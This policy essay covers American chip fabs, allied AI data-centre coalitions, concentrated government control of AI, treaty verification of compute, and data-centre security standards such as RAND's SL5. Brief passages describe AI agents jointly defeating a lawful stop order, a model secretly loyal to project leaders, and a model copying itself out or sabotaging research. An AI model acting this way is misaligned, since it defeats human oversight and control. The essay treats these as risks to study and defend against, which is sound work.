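Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, said in 2022 that the American effort would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". He expected subsidies to increase American production somewhat, but at unit costs too high for the chips to compete on world markets. He thought tens of billions of dollars would not be enough.

Chang had already tried making chips in the United States. In 1996 TSMC and three customers set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, and he expected its costs to match Taiwan's. Nearly every expense exceeded the estimates, and the plant took four years to run normally. Even then, its profit margins on identical products were 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

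Much of Taiwan's advantage has been attributed to its cluster of suppliers and engineers. TSMC's managers say their Taiwanese fabs can get anything they need within an hour, so engineers can fix faults quickly and keep expensive machines running. A subsidy for one fab cannot recreate that cluster, because hundreds of smaller firms would also have to move.

Supporters can reply that TSMC was better prepared the second time, as Chang said when the company began installing equipment in Arizona. The head of its American business reported in 2024 that the share of working chips in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues call this a positive signal. But they add that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan, and that Arizona started with small chips, which are less likely to contain a defect than Nvidia's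 large ones.

A better answer is that a country may accept more expensive chips as insurance, if they keep its armed forces and essential industries supplied during a war. Chang's warning then concerns how long the public has to pay. If American production remains more expensive, companies may stop expanding or leave their fabs partly idle once the subsidies and tariffs end, and a one-time grant would not prevent this. His objection is stronger against the case for jobs and commercial competitiveness, which depends on the plants eventually supporting themselves.

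### Whether new fabs leave Taiwan less safe

Many Taiwanese people believe their chip industry protects them. According to this idea, known as the "silicon shield", China would hesitate to attack because it needs the chips, and the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its own supply. Moving production abroad could therefore weaken both protections. Patel and colleagues describe anxiety among Taiwan's government and public that sending advanced technology overseas will undermine the island's sovereignty.

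For now, too little production has moved to change this calculation much. Taiwan still has more than 90% of TSMC's capacity, 87% of its employees, its headquarters and its main research centre. If the United States lost access to Taiwan, Fab 21 could not make up for the loss.

Supporters of onshore fabs can also argue that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips helps China, because a blockade would put pressure on every government that might come to the island's aid. A country with some domestic supply could withstand that pressure for longer. The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines.

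The two countries' interests still conflict. As American fabs become better insurance, the United States would lose less by abandoning Taiwan. The effect is slight while the American share of advanced output is 2.3%, but Taiwan would have more reason to worry if that share approached the 28% that the industry forecasts.

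## The case against going it alone or concentrating control

Other partners besides Taiwan have a stake in what the United States builds at home. American AI also depends on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and foreign customers, so some critics would share the build-out among allies. Others fear what a government could do with computing power that it alone controls. A third group would use the same data centres and fabs to limit AI development.

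### Why allies might build together

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Electricity is the main constraint. They cite an estimate that AI data centres will need over 100 GW worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity, and by one estimate it gained only about 50 GW of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Together, the United States, its main allies and India generated nearly three times the American total, which would put a coalition ahead of China.

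That comparison makes the coalition look somewhat stronger than it is, because homes and factories already use most of this electricity. A new data centre depends on how much supply each country can add, and how quickly.

The other arguments for sharing are political and commercial. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, and spreading construction across several countries would reduce the burden on any one region. Some countries' privacy laws require companies to process certain data within the country, and services such as live translation may need a data centre near their users, so some computing power has to be abroad.

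The coalition would be a loose network with no treaty organisation. Members might speed up their reviews of each other's investments, do joint research on AI safety and agree on common rules for reporting accidents. The United States could also give members better access to advanced chips in return for shared standards on matters such as data centre security. This would extend the Institute for Progress's bargain to other countries, with access to chips offered instead of land and permits.

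Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that most subsidies for data centres waste public money. India, for example, has offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of a single 100 MW site more than $500 million. A project that gets power quickly earns enough to need no help, and in the researchers' financial model, a year's delay costs an owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They would prefer a government to offer faster approval to projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades.

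This argument applies to commercial data centres, which can find paying customers. It doesn't cover a classified site or a university's supercomputer, and it has little bearing on chip plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that there may be a case for supporting manufacturers of scarce grid equipment. But they are wary of using the Defense Production Act to give favoured customers priority, which is one of the main forms of help in the Institute for Progress's plan.

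### The risks of building abroad

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

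Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens a research project on such risks. An owner can reinforce buildings, put them underground or install anti-drone defences, but these measures are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. A host government cannot guarantee that a site won't be hit, even if it promises to protect it.

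Brookings also describes risks that exist in peacetime. Foreign spies or dishonest employees could steal model weights or tamper with equipment. The host country's courts or intelligence agencies could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even a close ally's laws may conflict with American interests. A host could also use the data centres as leverage in a dispute, because moving them would be slow and costly.

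Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the same leverage as a reason for allies to join. They compare hosting AI data centres with membership of the oil cartel OPEC. Even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real harm if a country could credibly threaten to take it offline. This leverage would attract hosts but also create a risk for the United States, so a coalition agreement would have to limit it.

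The drone strikes are strong evidence against concentrating data centres in the Gulf but weak evidence against building in Canada or Finland. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves cite the strikes as a reason to look beyond the Gulf, whose states together generated less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States in 2023. Theft, local law and dependence would still be concerns in friendlier countries. Brookings leaves estimates of how likely these problems are to later papers. Its funding comes from Google's charitable arm, and Google has a large commercial interest in where governments let companies build.

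Brookings accepts some overseas sites, but wants the United States to decide which work can happen in which countries. American companies could, for example, keep training at home and use allied data centres to serve customers. But a company that serves its best model from a foreign site has to put a copy of the weights there, so this division would protect unfinished research better than finished models.

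Advocates of building in the United States can reply that American projects are already among the fastest, and that the US government can reform its own permits and grid rules but not Germany's. The Institute for Progress's point about protection by American intelligence agencies is a good argument for keeping the most sensitive training in the United States. It is a weaker argument for keeping everyday inference there, because foreign customers may need it nearby.

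Advocates of national compute in Britain or Canada object that an American-led coalition would leave the "off switch" in American hands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a foreign-run data centre gives its host no automatic control over the models inside, and that a local copy of a model soon falls behind if its developer stops supplying updates. But they answer that a host can still tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has invested billions on its territory. A coalition could therefore give smaller allies more influence over AI, but not the independence that some of them want.

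### Who could refuse the government

The fear of concentrated power became more concrete in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a penalty it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the label would bar Anthropic from government contracts and force Pentagon contractors to cut ties with it. Officials reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), a summary of an article by a technology policy analyst.

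The Pentagon went ahead with the designation. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) reports that on 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in its favour while the case continues.

Anthropic could refuse because it controlled its models, and it could challenge the government's retaliation in court. A government that owned the chips and held a copy of the weights could ignore a developer's objections and keep using the model in secret. Each step towards self-sufficiency removes a party that could refuse, though owning the chips alone would not be enough to let a government do this.

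Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging developers into a single national project would remove the check they place on each other. Rival developers have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best models, which gives outsiders access. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few independent experts would be able to find out. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

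Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but has little confidence in this, partly because it is unclear how merging would affect security.

A government could reach a similar result without buying any AI company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take most of the available computing power, so that nobody else could train a leading model. The wording of the Act appears to allow this, but lawyers disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

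Free-market critics object to state ownership more broadly. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats current proposals as the latest in a long series of calls to manage powerful technologies centrally. The government's stake in Intel is also one of many. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts US government stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control with no exit strategy.

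### Contractors and automated control

Hiring contractors to run the machines divides power between the government and a company, but does not ensure that outsiders can see what they do. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, finds that the Pentagon often hides basic facts about its AI systems from Congress and the public, including how well they work. Because many of these systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to monitor them. A classified data centre could make this worse, because the secrecy that protects the model also keeps out journalists and independent researchers.

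Control could also fail inside the data centre if AI agents run it. Data centre operators increasingly use agents to schedule work, manage accounts and defend against hackers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, consider a case in which civilian leaders lawfully order a program to stop but cannot enforce the order and have no independent way to regain control. They might still have all their legal powers and own the hardware. In a worked model with five agents, no single agent could defeat the order from the normal starting conditions, but 10 of the 31 possible groupings could. An official who approved each agent separately would therefore miss the danger.

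Sahoo and Shenk propose that officials test the agents' permissions in combination, and that a stop order remain in force when something goes wrong, even if this blocks some legitimate restarts. They worked the example out by hand and ran no experiment. The example shows that one design is flawed, but not how common such designs are or whether real agents would behave this way. Sahoo and Shenk also make no prediction about a political takeover.

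### Laws, boards and dissent

Most of the proposed safeguards give Congress a larger role. Rozenshtein and ITIF want Congress to set the rules for military AI, rather than leave them to bargaining between officials and a supplier. O'Keefe would require congressional approval before the executive branch uses advanced AI in the functions it could most easily abuse. This rule would apply whether the government owned the chips or rented them, so it addresses the danger better than a ban on public ownership would.

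Congress could also attach conditions to federal funding. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the commerce secretary to offer financial support to qualifying data centre projects. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* points out that Congress controls federal spending and can therefore demand oversight of any project that receives federal money.

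For a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could object anonymously through a representative, and managers and engineers could trigger an emergency pause. Urgent warnings would go directly to senior leaders through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the 1959 system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

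These measures would help honest leaders learn about problems in time, but would do less to restrain dishonest ones, who could dismiss the board's members or ignore its decisions. Forethought makes a similar point about checks and balances in general, arguing that a government can reverse its own policy more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Its suggestions include letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and barring the project from political lobbying. But Forethought had not seen a plan that seemed strong enough.

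Supporters of government compute reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies that voters cannot remove. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues on these grounds that such a dangerous technology should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Supporters can add that the AI Arsenal would be much smaller than the companies' clusters and would mostly run models the companies trained.

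The point about size eases the worry that the government will monopolise AI development. It is less reassuring about surveillance, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The point about private power is fair, but it supports stronger laws for both companies and the state more than shifting power from one to the other. Public systems for outside researchers, such as Britain's AIRR, raise much less concern because they spread access across hundreds of projects.

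### How states could verify a limit on AI

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any national project to keep the option of stopping, and to develop ways to check that other countries have stopped too. Other researchers would make these checks the main use of AI hardware. They think advanced AI could escape human control or help terrorists cause mass deaths, and that competing states will not slow down unless they can verify each other's promises.

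If several governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, inspectors would start by registering existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how each country could declare its data centres and let inspectors count the chips and install cameras to ensure that no chips leave unnoticed. This requires no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments let inspectors in.

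New chips would be added to the register at the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which monitors follow each chip through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Governments would normally not let chips or chipmaking machines leave the system, and would halt production at any fab that monitors could not track. Such a system is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated.

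Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. Each data centre could keep a record of its jobs, and inspectors could repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group has 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside. Such groups could answer users' questions efficiently but would be poor at training a large model together.

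Even mid-sized public machines would need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals whose strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations for a training run. Britain's Isambard-AI could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under two months if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

Special chips could make inspections less intrusive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that checks its work. The second processor could certify that a model's training stayed below the agreed limit without revealing anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these certifications. The processor could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, and block the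 chip if the owner failed to install regular updates.

Nobody has yet built a version that could withstand an attack by a determined state, and Petrie and colleagues expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. He argues that states should aim for devices that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, rather than wait for devices that nobody can break into. An agreement in the next few years would still have to rely mainly on human inspectors.

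### Hidden chips and secret sites

The hardest task is finding chips that a government has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten write that researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for much of the rest and leave roughly a million unexplained, which would roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster. One of the proposals they compare would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites cannot reliably spot sites that small, so inspectors would have to find them through sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

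Secure data centres would help by keeping stolen models off unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart include protecting model weights among the measures that governments should start early. A few large, well-guarded sites would also be easier to inspect than many small ones.

Government-owned sites could be harder to inspect, however, because few states would welcome foreign inspectors into a building that holds their intelligence secrets. The AI Arsenal's portable data centres would be especially difficult to monitor. A treaty could exempt military sites, but some of the most dangerous uses of AI might take place there.

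### What more national fabs would change

Each additional country with a leading-edge fab adds another government that must sign the agreement and admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrated compute makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part, and the same reasoning applies to chip production. A country with its own fabs could also leave the agreement and keep making chips, so the threat of cutting off its chip supply would do less to deter it.

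The effect of new chip plants on verification depends more on who controls the supply chain than on where the plants are. TSMC's plants in Arizona add another site to inspect, but the company is the same and still relies on ASML's machines. Japan's Rapidus would add a company, but it also depends on foreign equipment. A Chinese industry that needed neither TSMC nor ASML would weaken verification much more. American export controls help keep compute concentrated for now, but they also give China a strong reason to build such an industry.

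Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years and that nobody today could secretly build a fab for the best AI chips. Ansari is more worried that the opportunity will pass before the monitoring hardware is ready. On either view, the fabs under construction in the United States and Japan are a modest obstacle so far.

Mutual trust may be a bigger problem. Petrie and colleagues say that all parties would have to be satisfied with the supply chain for the sealed cases and checking processors. A government might want a closely guarded domestic fab because it trusts nobody else to make its chips, but its rivals would have the same doubts about chips from that fab. Foreign inspectors could reduce those doubts, but they would also weaken the secrecy that the fab was supposed to provide.

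Advocates of the build-out reply that limiting it would give authoritarian states the advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this argument against the moratorium on data centre construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. They add that a clear lead for democracies would make AI safer, because developers in a close race are under more pressure to neglect safety.

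This argument is stronger against one country stopping alone than against an agreement that also binds its rivals. A lead may also be hard to keep. Forethought warns that an American push could prompt China to speed up, and that leaders who had justified the effort as a race might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

The advocates' better reply is that the United States may not need an agreement yet. Scher and Thiergart accept that strict export controls and very strong security for model weights could let Washington control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a time. Congress would have to pass such a law, and the approach would work only while China remained well behind.

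An agreement also faces political problems. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the monitoring is technically possible. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what either would do if it caught the other cheating.

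## Can a data centre be secured against a hostile state?

Many of the proposals so far, including the Institute for Progress's compute zones and treaties that limit training, rely on data centres that a determined foreign state cannot break into. Nobody is known to have built one for advanced AI. Security researchers can describe in some detail what such a site would need, and they are more confident about sites that only run finished models than about sites that train new ones.

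### RAND's five security levels

The five-level scale comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined each security level by the group it should stop. They also listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from password theft to bribery, and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

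| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

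The same states can be the attackers at both of the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to withstand, while they reserve their greatest effort for a handful of targets.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, but that someone could only "plausibly" claim this for an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND thought that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

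The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and about the danger from insiders, but disagreed sharply about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. This is hard to settle from experience because states hide their best methods and many intrusions go unnoticed for years, so a company with no known breach may still have had one.

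### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI developers, has since turned RAND's top level into more specific rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. $1 billion is less than 3% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at the price Amazon's federal plans imply, so stealing a leading model could be cheap for a state.

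The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It expects the first user to be a company close to automating AI research, because a rival that stole the company's model could use it to develop better ones.

The outermost layer is an air-gapped network, which can include several data centres and offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

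This network contains *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents can test new code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so the limit should hold even if an intruder controls the software inside.

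The buildings follow the American intelligence agencies' construction standard for secret work. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers emit. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop others from following them in. Racks that process the model weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

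The next layer of protection is in the AI chips. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before they leave. It also encrypts what it sends to other chips, runs only signed code and can prove its identity to other machines. An intruder who controls the server should therefore be unable to read the model. Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

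Staff are divided into five grades by level of access. Only people in the highest grade may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on a model. The company rescreens everyone at least every 18 months, and those with the most access at least every 13 months. Staff in the higher grades must also report foreign contacts and travel, and accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

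Finally, the company checks its suppliers and inspects important components for tampering before use and periodically afterwards. Because an enemy could also contaminate training data, the company keeps new data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current tool can reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

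These layers mainly address spying and covert sabotage. Little in the draft would protect a site from an armed strike like the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres. The draft leaves measures specifically for an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research to later versions, though many defences against spies would help with that too.

### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

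The cap on outgoing data limits how quickly a thief can copy a model. The minimum time is the model's size divided by the permitted rate. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, it would take a little over two hours.

The one-megabit figure is an illustration, because the draft sets no number and tells companies to choose a cap that suits the size of their models. RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest models already took up terabytes. A ten-terabyte model would take over two and a half years to copy at that rate. A thief who accepted a compressed, less accurate copy would need less time.

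A delay of 93 days would give the defenders time to notice the theft, but it would not by itself defeat an attacker who has years to complete it. A thief who wanted to stay hidden in normal traffic would have to copy more slowly still. A cap of ten kilobits per second would extend the theft of one terabyte to about 25 years.

But the cap also limits legitimate output. English text takes about six bytes a word, so one megabit per second allows roughly 20,000 words a second before compression, enough to send answers to 500 people at once at 40 words a second each. That could be too little for a company that runs thousands of AI agents on research, and a cap of ten kilobits per second would leave only about 200 words a second for all users combined. To reduce output, Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or having the model send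 short plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that a cap could suit a few hundred analysts who need written answers, but would rule out a public service with millions of users or a model that produces large amounts of video.

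A cap also does little to protect ideas. In *Security*, a talk she gave while setting up the task force, Thiergart (2025) noted that a valuable research secret may be only a few lines of code, which an employee could memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, finds that protecting such secrets from highly capable states could require isolated workplaces and restrictions on remote work and travel. A company could therefore protect its current model well and still lose the methods a rival needs to train a similar one.

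### Running a finished model and training a new one

RAND became more optimistic when it looked only at inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design that meets SL5. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices that physically restrict data to one direction. Engineers would include as few features as possible and use *formal methods* to prove mathematically that a component meets its specification.

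According to RAND, organisations can build such a site today with proven technologies. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was out of reach, but that study also considered training, research and services open to the public, so the two findings may be compatible. Nobody has yet tested the design as a complete site, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step. A formal proof also covers only what its specification describes, so it cannot rule out every mistake or physical attack.

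The design suits only a narrow range of uses because its software is fixed, its connections to the outside are limited, and few people can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could accept these restrictions to analyse secret documents, but they would not work for a company that constantly updates its models and sells them to the public.

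Even a perfectly secure inference site protects only the copies of a model's weights stored there. If the Pentagon ran a commercial model at such a site, a thief could try to steal the same weights from the developer's data centre. The site would still protect the government's questions and answers, prevent tampering with the local copy, and secure any version the government had trained further on secret data. To protect the original weights, the developer would need comparable security everywhere it trained, stored or ran the model.

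Training is harder to secure because engineers revise the code, new data arrives, and the weights change continually during the work. Hardware also has to be replaced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the first public draft of guidance from the standards body NIST, reports that hardware in the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. Someone has to replace at least some of the failed parts, so a rule that admits few people has to allow for frequent repairs.

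Security conflicts most with training one model at several sites, which companies do when no single site has enough electricity. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together in nearly real time. They warn that such links give attackers more places to intercept traffic.

The SL5 draft would forbid this way of working for the most sensitive models. Each weight enclave would have to be in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Any data too large for the data cap would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites might then be impossible or require very different methods. They speculate that, for example, each site could train on its own for a day and then exchange updates with the others by courier.

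They leave open whether the ban is necessary, because they don't know whether several encryption devices in a row can adequately protect a long-distance link against a capable state. If the devices can't, a company that wants to train its best model at SL5 will need enough power at one site to do so. A single 5 GW site would then have a security advantage over five 1 GW sites, even if the smaller ones were quicker to build. It would also give a saboteur a single target.

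### What current data centres lack

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security about ordinary AI data centres. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (Grunewald and Brass-Gershovich) concludes that the sites now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and identifies three neglected problems.

One threat is *side-channel attacks*, in which someone learns secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. AI chips probably have weak defences against these attacks, but independent researchers struggle to check because chipmakers keep their designs secret. A second threat is tampering with equipment before it reaches the site, which could affect cables and cooling systems as well as chips. IAPS is particularly concerned about components made in China. A third is an intruder moving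 the model weights out over the main network or the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines. Defenders have an advantage here, because a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed and impossible to memorise.

Guo and Tomlinson find further gaps by comparing AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. AI sites take in more outside data and serve more users, so more of their systems are exposed. Several customers may share the same chips, and one customer's data can remain in a chip's memory if the operator doesn't clear it properly. Small control processors on each server let staff restart and repair machines remotely, but an intruder who took them over could operate below the operating system, where ordinary security software cannot detect intrusions.

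Scale also makes an intruder harder to find. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that common monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data. Owners may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious system, because every hour of lost computing is expensive.

There is no established standard for closing these gaps, according to both IAPS and the NIST draft. The NIST draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, covers only computers and their networks. It leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chains mainly to other work. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled presentations on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's own AI centre. Government and industry therefore have several candidate standards, but there is still no recognised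 SL5 certificate that a lender or public agency could ask a data centre to provide.

The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives enough assurance. Outside testing would give more assurance. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military hackers test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with methods that private testers cannot copy. Owners would have to fix serious flaws quickly.

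It is hard to tell from outside how far companies still have to go. Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. The Harrises' study of the same year found the companies badly exposed, but they also reported that security had improved somewhat, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Both judgements are more than a year old, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details needed to update them.

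### Whether owners can add security later

The evidence favours building security into a data centre from the start, but does not support the stronger claim, often made by advocates of early action, that this is always necessary. IAPS finds that early measures are simpler and cheaper, and "sometimes necessary". Thiergart and colleagues say that owners cannot add the slowest measures "on short notice". Nevo wants the government to study whether existing sites could be upgraded, which implies that upgrades have not been ruled out.

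Some layers are harder to upgrade than others. A company can change its approval rules, restrict software, install encryption devices and add a data cap at a working site, although its staff would have to adapt. It would struggle to build a continuous shielded shell around a hall already full of pipes, cables and running servers. Shielded racks might avoid some of that work. The draft does not yet specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could determine whether many existing sites are suitable.

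Security is harder to add to a chip than to a building, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. A chipmaker needs to know about the requirement years earlier, before it completes the design. But chips are replaced much sooner than buildings, which may remain in use for decades. An owner whose current chips lack a protection can therefore buy better ones in the next generation, as long as customers have persuaded a manufacturer to make them.

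The task force's plan depends on this difference. A company would prepare the building, chips and supplier contracts in advance, and impose the most disruptive rules only when it had a model that needed them. This would keep early costs down and strengthens the case for attaching security conditions to federal help before construction begins. However, a company might activate the protection too late, and an enemy who had already tampered with the equipment or copied the research would keep that advantage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the task force, predicts that without a change of course SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

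### Whether companies can vet their own staff

The task force's draft calls its staff rules the strongest "feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but lists whether they are adequate as one of its main open questions. Employees would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and people with the most access would also go through interviews and reference checks. However, a company can use only the records that private employers may lawfully see, and state laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor its staff.

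A foreign intelligence agency can prepare a recruit's background, or put pressure on an honest employee years after the company hired them. A private employer would be unlikely to discover either without information from its own country's intelligence services. Private vetting alone therefore seems inadequate against the attacker that SL5 assumes, though it could screen out many of the dishonest employees covered by SL3.

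Thiergart argues that ordinary US government clearances would also cause problems, because the process is too slow for AI companies and many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She thinks the companies need a new system that can admit trustworthy foreigners. Nevo proposes that government agencies develop faster screening for AI staff, and notes that nuclear power regulation is a precedent for special rules. Congress might have to change employment law to allow such screening.

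Clearances do not stop every spy. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches, although the government vets their staff. The other security layers therefore have to limit what one disloyal person can do. Two-person approval forces a spy to recruit or deceive a colleague, and a hardware cap still applies if both are disloyal.

Reducing the number of people with access also helps, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go. Some thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access. Others considered such a sharp cut unnecessary or impractical. With tools that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, a company could restrict full access without stopping most of its research.

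### What SL5 would cost

We found no published estimates of how much SL5 would add to the price of a data centre, how long it would delay construction or how much it would slow research. The closest figure is the "tens of billions" that Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, gives for building full-scale SL5 facilities, which the government would own and operate with private partners. Nevo proposes building them as part of a national effort lasting two to three years, after a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models.

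That figure covers whole facilities, with no breakdown. At the price implied by Amazon's plans, an ordinary one-gigawatt site would already cost about $38 billion, so the estimate is almost no help in working out the extra cost of security. Shielding, guards and special equipment might add a modest or a large percentage to the cost of a site.

Delay could matter as much as construction costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100 MW American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grew in proportion to capacity, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5 billion. Security measures that added a hypothetical 10% to the price of such a site would cost $3.8 billion, about as much as a nine-month delay. This suggests that a government could lower the cost of security considerably by approving secure designs quickly.

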